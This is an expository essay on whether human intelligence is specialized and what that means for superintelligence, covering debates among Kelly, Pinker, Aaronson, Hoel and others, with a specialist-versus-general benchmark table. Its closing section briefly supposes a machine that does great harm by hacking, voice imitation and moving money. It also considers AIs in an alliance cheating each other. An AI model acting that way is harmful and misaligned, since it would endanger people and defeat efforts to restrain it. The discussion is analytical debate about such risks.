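Many human limits seem to come from biology rather than from something that affects all minds, which makes them weaker evidence about minds in general. The blogger Kaura lists several in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and a bigger brain would use more energy and produce more heat. Smaller neurons would shorten the distances that signals travel, but neurons much smaller than ours would fire at random. Heat and the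 distances between parts also limit computers, but pelvis size and the amount of food a forager can find don't.

Kaura adds that evolution shaped people to reproduce and to get along in groups, which takes abilities that are of little use in physics. An engineer building a machine to do physics could leave those abilities out. If that is right, human specialization gives machines more room to surpass people, as LeCun expects them to.

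### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Pinker objects to the idea of superintelligence because he defines intelligence as the ability to use information to reach a goal in an environment, not as a substance a machine could have more of. For example, whether a basketball tactic is smart can depend on whether you want to win or lose, and on whether you are playing under professional or college rules. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He therefore expects engineers to build "better and better gadgets", but not a machine with an all-purpose ability to solve problems. He doubts that anyone would care whether the best self-driving car was also a good babysitter.

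In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) admits that he can't define general intelligence. Instead he describes a machine that he thinks almost anyone would call superintelligent. It says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times as fast. Given the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson then adds equally fast versions of the mathematician John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker, along with thousands of copies. He doesn't expect engineers to build AI by imitating brains, and uses the example only to show that superintelligence is a meaningful idea.

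The example works even if Einstein's intelligence was specialized. His fast copy would have every human limitation, such as being unable to find its way around a four-dimensional city, but it would do about 19 years of thinking in a week. So a specialized intelligence can be scaled up, and it could become far better than any person at the things people do.

Pinker replied that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein had trouble accepting quantum physics, and in the 1950s he thought that only a world government could save humanity. Pinker doubts that we would call a machine superintelligent for giving such advice in seconds. He may be right that the word wouldn't fit, but a machine that was superhuman only at physics could still change the world.

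Pinker also argued that speed is little help in searching for a scientific theory, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra bit of length doubles the number of theories to check, a machine a thousand times as fast could check theories only about ten bits longer in the same time, since 2^10 is 1,024. Aaronson answered that this would be true of a machine that tried theories blindly. The machine he imagined would have Einstein's talent for knowing where to look, so it would make Einstein's discoveries sooner.

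Pinker makes a stronger point when he says that experiments take time. Suppose a laboratory spends 80% of its time thinking and 20% waiting for results. If its scientists thought a thousand times as fast, the laboratory would work only about five times as fast. Yudkowsky also expects some loss of this kind, and suggests in the MIRI reply that speeding up AI researchers a thousandfold might speed up their progress only fiftyfold. But like Kelly's point about the collider, this objection would apply equally to a perfectly general mind.

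### Superman's powers

When the debate resumed, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Anyone can imagine flight, enormous strength and X-ray vision, and would recognize someone who had them. But no single kind of body produces all these powers, and an athlete who takes more steroids will not eventually fly. Pinker thinks "superintelligence" is likewise a list of imagined abilities, with no mechanism that would produce them.

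Aaronson replied that this changes the question. He calls an idea coherent if we could recognize an example of it. A perpetual motion machine is coherent in this sense, even though the laws of physics rule it out. If superintelligence is also something we would recognize, then whether anyone will build it is an engineering question. Pinker rejected the test because someone could claim they would recognize a square circle by its four equal sides and constant radius.

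Aaronson has the better argument about coherence, since his sped-up Einstein is much easier to imagine in detail than a square circle. Pinker is right that having one word for many abilities doesn't mean that one mechanism produces them. But people have most of Superman's powers today because engineers built airplanes, cranes and X-ray machines separately, and superhuman thinking might also arrive as a collection of separate tools.

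### Joining the gadgets together

A collection of superhuman skills is more useful if something decides which skill to use and what to do with the results. A film producer does this without being able to act, light a set or write music, because she knows whom to hire and can judge their work. A machine could similarly specialize in dividing up problems. For example, a language model that can run other software can win at chess by using a chess program to choose its moves, even though it isn't good at chess itself.

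Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who defends Kelly in an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, doubts that skills are so easy to combine. He wrote his doctoral thesis on how to measure when a system breaks down into separate parts, and says that large integrated systems are hard to build. Kaura accepts that combining skills takes a lot of resources, but points out that people have built airliners even though they combine their skills very inefficiently. They have to put what they know into words and hope that others understand, while the parts of a machine could exchange information directly.

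A machine made of specialized parts, like a hospital made of departments, could be general without any single general faculty, as long as it could also divide up problems that nobody had prepared it for.

### Does a jack of all trades have to lose?

Kelly compares a general mind to a Swiss Army knife, which does many things but none of them very well. Hoel calls the engineering trade-off behind this the "No Free Lunch principle". He argues for it from evolution rather than from the mathematical theorem of the same name, because the theorem ignores how likely different problems are.

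Hoel imagines an organism better suited to every environment than anything living there. It would tolerate more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, be hardier than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal that can survive extreme conditions) and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Evolution couldn't produce this creature, and Hoel thinks it is equally impossible for one brain or network to play perfect Go, spot two identical pixels in a screen of noise, bluff at poker and plan to take over the world. A machine that did fairly well at everything would lose its work to specialists, just as he thinks people are already losing theirs.

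Goldfeder and colleagues apply the same idea to machine learning. A system with limited computing power has less available for each task if it covers many. Tasks can also interfere with each other, because training on one changes connections in the network that another needs, a problem called negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They expect engineers to need less and less expert knowledge about proteins to build such a system, but still to get better results from one that works only on proteins than from one that also handles other tasks.

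The argument from limited resources assumes that the systems being compared have equal resources. If a specialist puts ten units of computing power into one task, a generalist that splits ten units between two tasks can put only five into each, and will probably do worse at both. But a generalist with a hundred units can put fifty into each and beat specialists that have only ten. A specialist with a hundred units would probably beat that generalist, but human brains have far less power available than machines can have. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while large data centers use more than a million times as much.

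A reader of Hoel's essay added that trade-offs become unavoidable only at the limit of what is possible, and that people may be far from that limit. Repacking a badly packed suitcase can make room for more shirts and more shoes, but once it is full, more shirts mean fewer shoes. Hoel's imaginary organism has to beat the best living thing in every environment, whereas a machine only has to beat people. Kaura similarly argues that although people are much less hardy than tardigrades, they could clear a square kilometer of tardigrades if they wanted to, and tardigrades couldn't do the same to people.

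### When learning more tasks helps

Translation experiments show that tasks sharing a network can interfere with each other, and that a larger network can overcome the interference. In 2019 researchers at Google trained single networks to translate between English and about a hundred other languages. Languages with little training text gained a lot from sharing a network. But languages with plenty of text, such as French, did worse as the researchers added more languages. When they made the network much larger, it translated better than separate networks trained on one pair of languages each.

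Experiments with robots have given similar results. In 2023 a group of laboratories pooled data from 22 kinds of robot. For robots with little data of their own, a model trained on the whole pool succeeded about 50% more often than the methods each laboratory had developed for its own robot. For robots with plenty of data, that model did no better than one trained on the robot's own data, but a much larger model did better. In both translation and robotics, the tasks seem to have interfered with each other mainly because the network was too small.

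AlphaFold itself has become broader. The version that Goldfeder and colleagues cite worked only on proteins. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, and did so better than programs designed for just one of these tasks.

All these tasks are related, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning one task can help with a related one. But nobody has shown that practice at folding laundry improves predictions about proteins. Goldfeder and colleagues also say that a broad system might match a specialist if it developed specialized parts or sent each task to a separate model. This exception greatly weakens their claim as an argument against general AI.

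As of late 2026, specialists still lead at some tasks, but general systems have overtaken them at others. The scores for mathematics, programming and medicine date from 2023 to 2025, when general systems moved ahead.

| Task | Specialist | General system | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, a chess program | A language model without a chess program | Specialist |
| Predicting protein shapes | AlphaFold | A language model without AlphaFold | Specialist |
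| Folding laundry | Gobano's robot, 99.5% success with towels | Physical Intelligence's robots, 52% success at varied chores | Specialist |
| Olympiad mathematics | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 28 points out of 42 (2024) | Gemini Deep Think, 35 points out of 42 (2025) | General |
| Programming olympiad | A version of OpenAI's o1 prepared for the contest, 213 points out of 600 | OpenAI's o3, 396 points on the same problems | General |
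| Medical exam questions | Med-PaLM 2, 86.5% | GPT-4 with carefully designed prompts, 90.2% | General |

The comparisons are rough because the two mathematics scores are for different years' problems, the robots did different chores, and o3 was newer and stronger than o1. Developers also train their general models intensively on mathematics and programming, so Goldfeder and colleagues could say that these models win partly by specializing. Still, the general systems won in the last three rows, so a general system doesn't always have to lose to a specialist. Specialists have kept their lead where the answer is a chess move or the position of an atom rather than text, and where a robot has to do the same job reliably all day.

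### A single scale of intelligence misleads

The premise does give some support to Kelly's first heresy, that minds don't fit on one scale. Suppose one system scores 90 on language and 40 on vision, and another scores 60 and 80. If both subjects count equally, the second system has the higher average, 70 to 65. If language counts three times as much as vision, the first does, 77.5 to 65. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that every comparison of intelligence depends on weights in this way, and that there are a vast number of goals and environments to weight and no correct way to do it. For any formula that scores minds, someone could propose an equally plausible one that gives very different results.

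Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat general intelligence as real. They define it as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, which people and machines can have to different degrees, with no sharp line between narrow and general intelligence. They reject only the idea that it is a single capacity or that one number can measure it without arbitrary choices.

Some researchers call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman abilities alongside mistakes that few people would make. For example, an image classifier might confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. That wouldn't prove that it lacked intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that people lack it. Likewise, one impressive result doesn't show that a system is good at other things.

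The case against a single scale of intelligence is strong, and it is supported by the opposite strengths of people and AI models on science questions and visual puzzles. But it doesn't apply to graphs of particular abilities, such as writing software or designing AI.

### Progress will be uneven

If people are good at what their ancestors needed, and machines are good at what their designers and training data prepare them for, machines won't surpass people at everything at once. In *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton's CITP, the computer scientist Ed Felten predicted that machines would pass people gradually, in one aspect of intelligence after another, and noted that this had been happening for years. He left open whether someone might eventually find a single method that outperforms people at nearly everything.

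One of Kaura's readers took the idea further, expecting slow progress and a great variety of AI systems rather than one that suddenly dominates. The reader argued that a machine might improve suddenly when engineers discover how intelligence works, if it is one simple method. But if a mind needs many specialized parts, engineers will have to improve them separately, and the weakest parts will hold back the rest.

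So far, AI has advanced much faster in mathematics than in housework, which supports the prediction of uneven progress. The prediction of slow progress is less certain, because the translation and robot experiments suggest that a larger network can improve many skills together. Progress can be both uneven and fast, and a system could surpass every human programmer while still being unable to clean a kitchen. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, following the philosopher Susan Schneider, warn that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman may be caught off guard.

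### Superhuman AI is impossible, or safe

Felten pointed out that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's heresies were true. It would only have to outperform us, and it could do that without resembling a human mind or growing without limit. He gave the example of baseball, where every major-league center fielder is better than he is at every skill the position requires.

A reader objected that we know which skills a center fielder needs, but not which skills make up intelligence. Not knowing those skills makes it harder to tell whether a machine has surpassed people in every way, but it isn't a reason to think that a machine couldn't.

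A machine wouldn't need to be better at everything to be dangerous, either. Kaura argues that it would only have to be better at enough of the kinds of problem that matter for controlling events, and that there might not be many of these. A machine that was much better than people at breaking into computers, imitating voices and moving money could do great harm even if it couldn't tell a joke or tie a shoelace. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky draws a comparison with a supernova, which isn't infinitely hot but is still too hot for a fireproof suit to protect you.

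Kaura considers whether people could defend themselves against a general AI with specialized AIs, each better than it at one job. This might work, but people would have to know which specialists to build before an attack came, and the general AI could use specialists too. Another reader suggests that a large alliance of cooperating AIs would restrain any that misbehaved. Kaura doubts the alliance would last once some members could gain by cheating. Their disagreement is about what AIs would want and how they would treat each other, and would be the same if human intelligence were completely general.

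Pinker thinks AI poses many separate dangers rather than a single one. A system that replaces workers may cause unemployment, and one that sorts people may treat them unfairly. He expects each danger to need its own remedy, as falls, fires and drownings do. On this view, even a world with only specialized AI would need protection from it.

The premise that human intelligence is specialized therefore gives almost no support to the claim that superhuman AI is impossible, and none to the claim that it would be safe. It is evidence only against the possibility of a machine that is best at everything. Hoel has moved closer to this position. In a note added to his 2017 essay, he acknowledges that single systems can now do many tasks well and says he expects human-equivalent AI in his lifetime. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible, and doubts that any AI will have the genie-like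 powers Bostrom describes.
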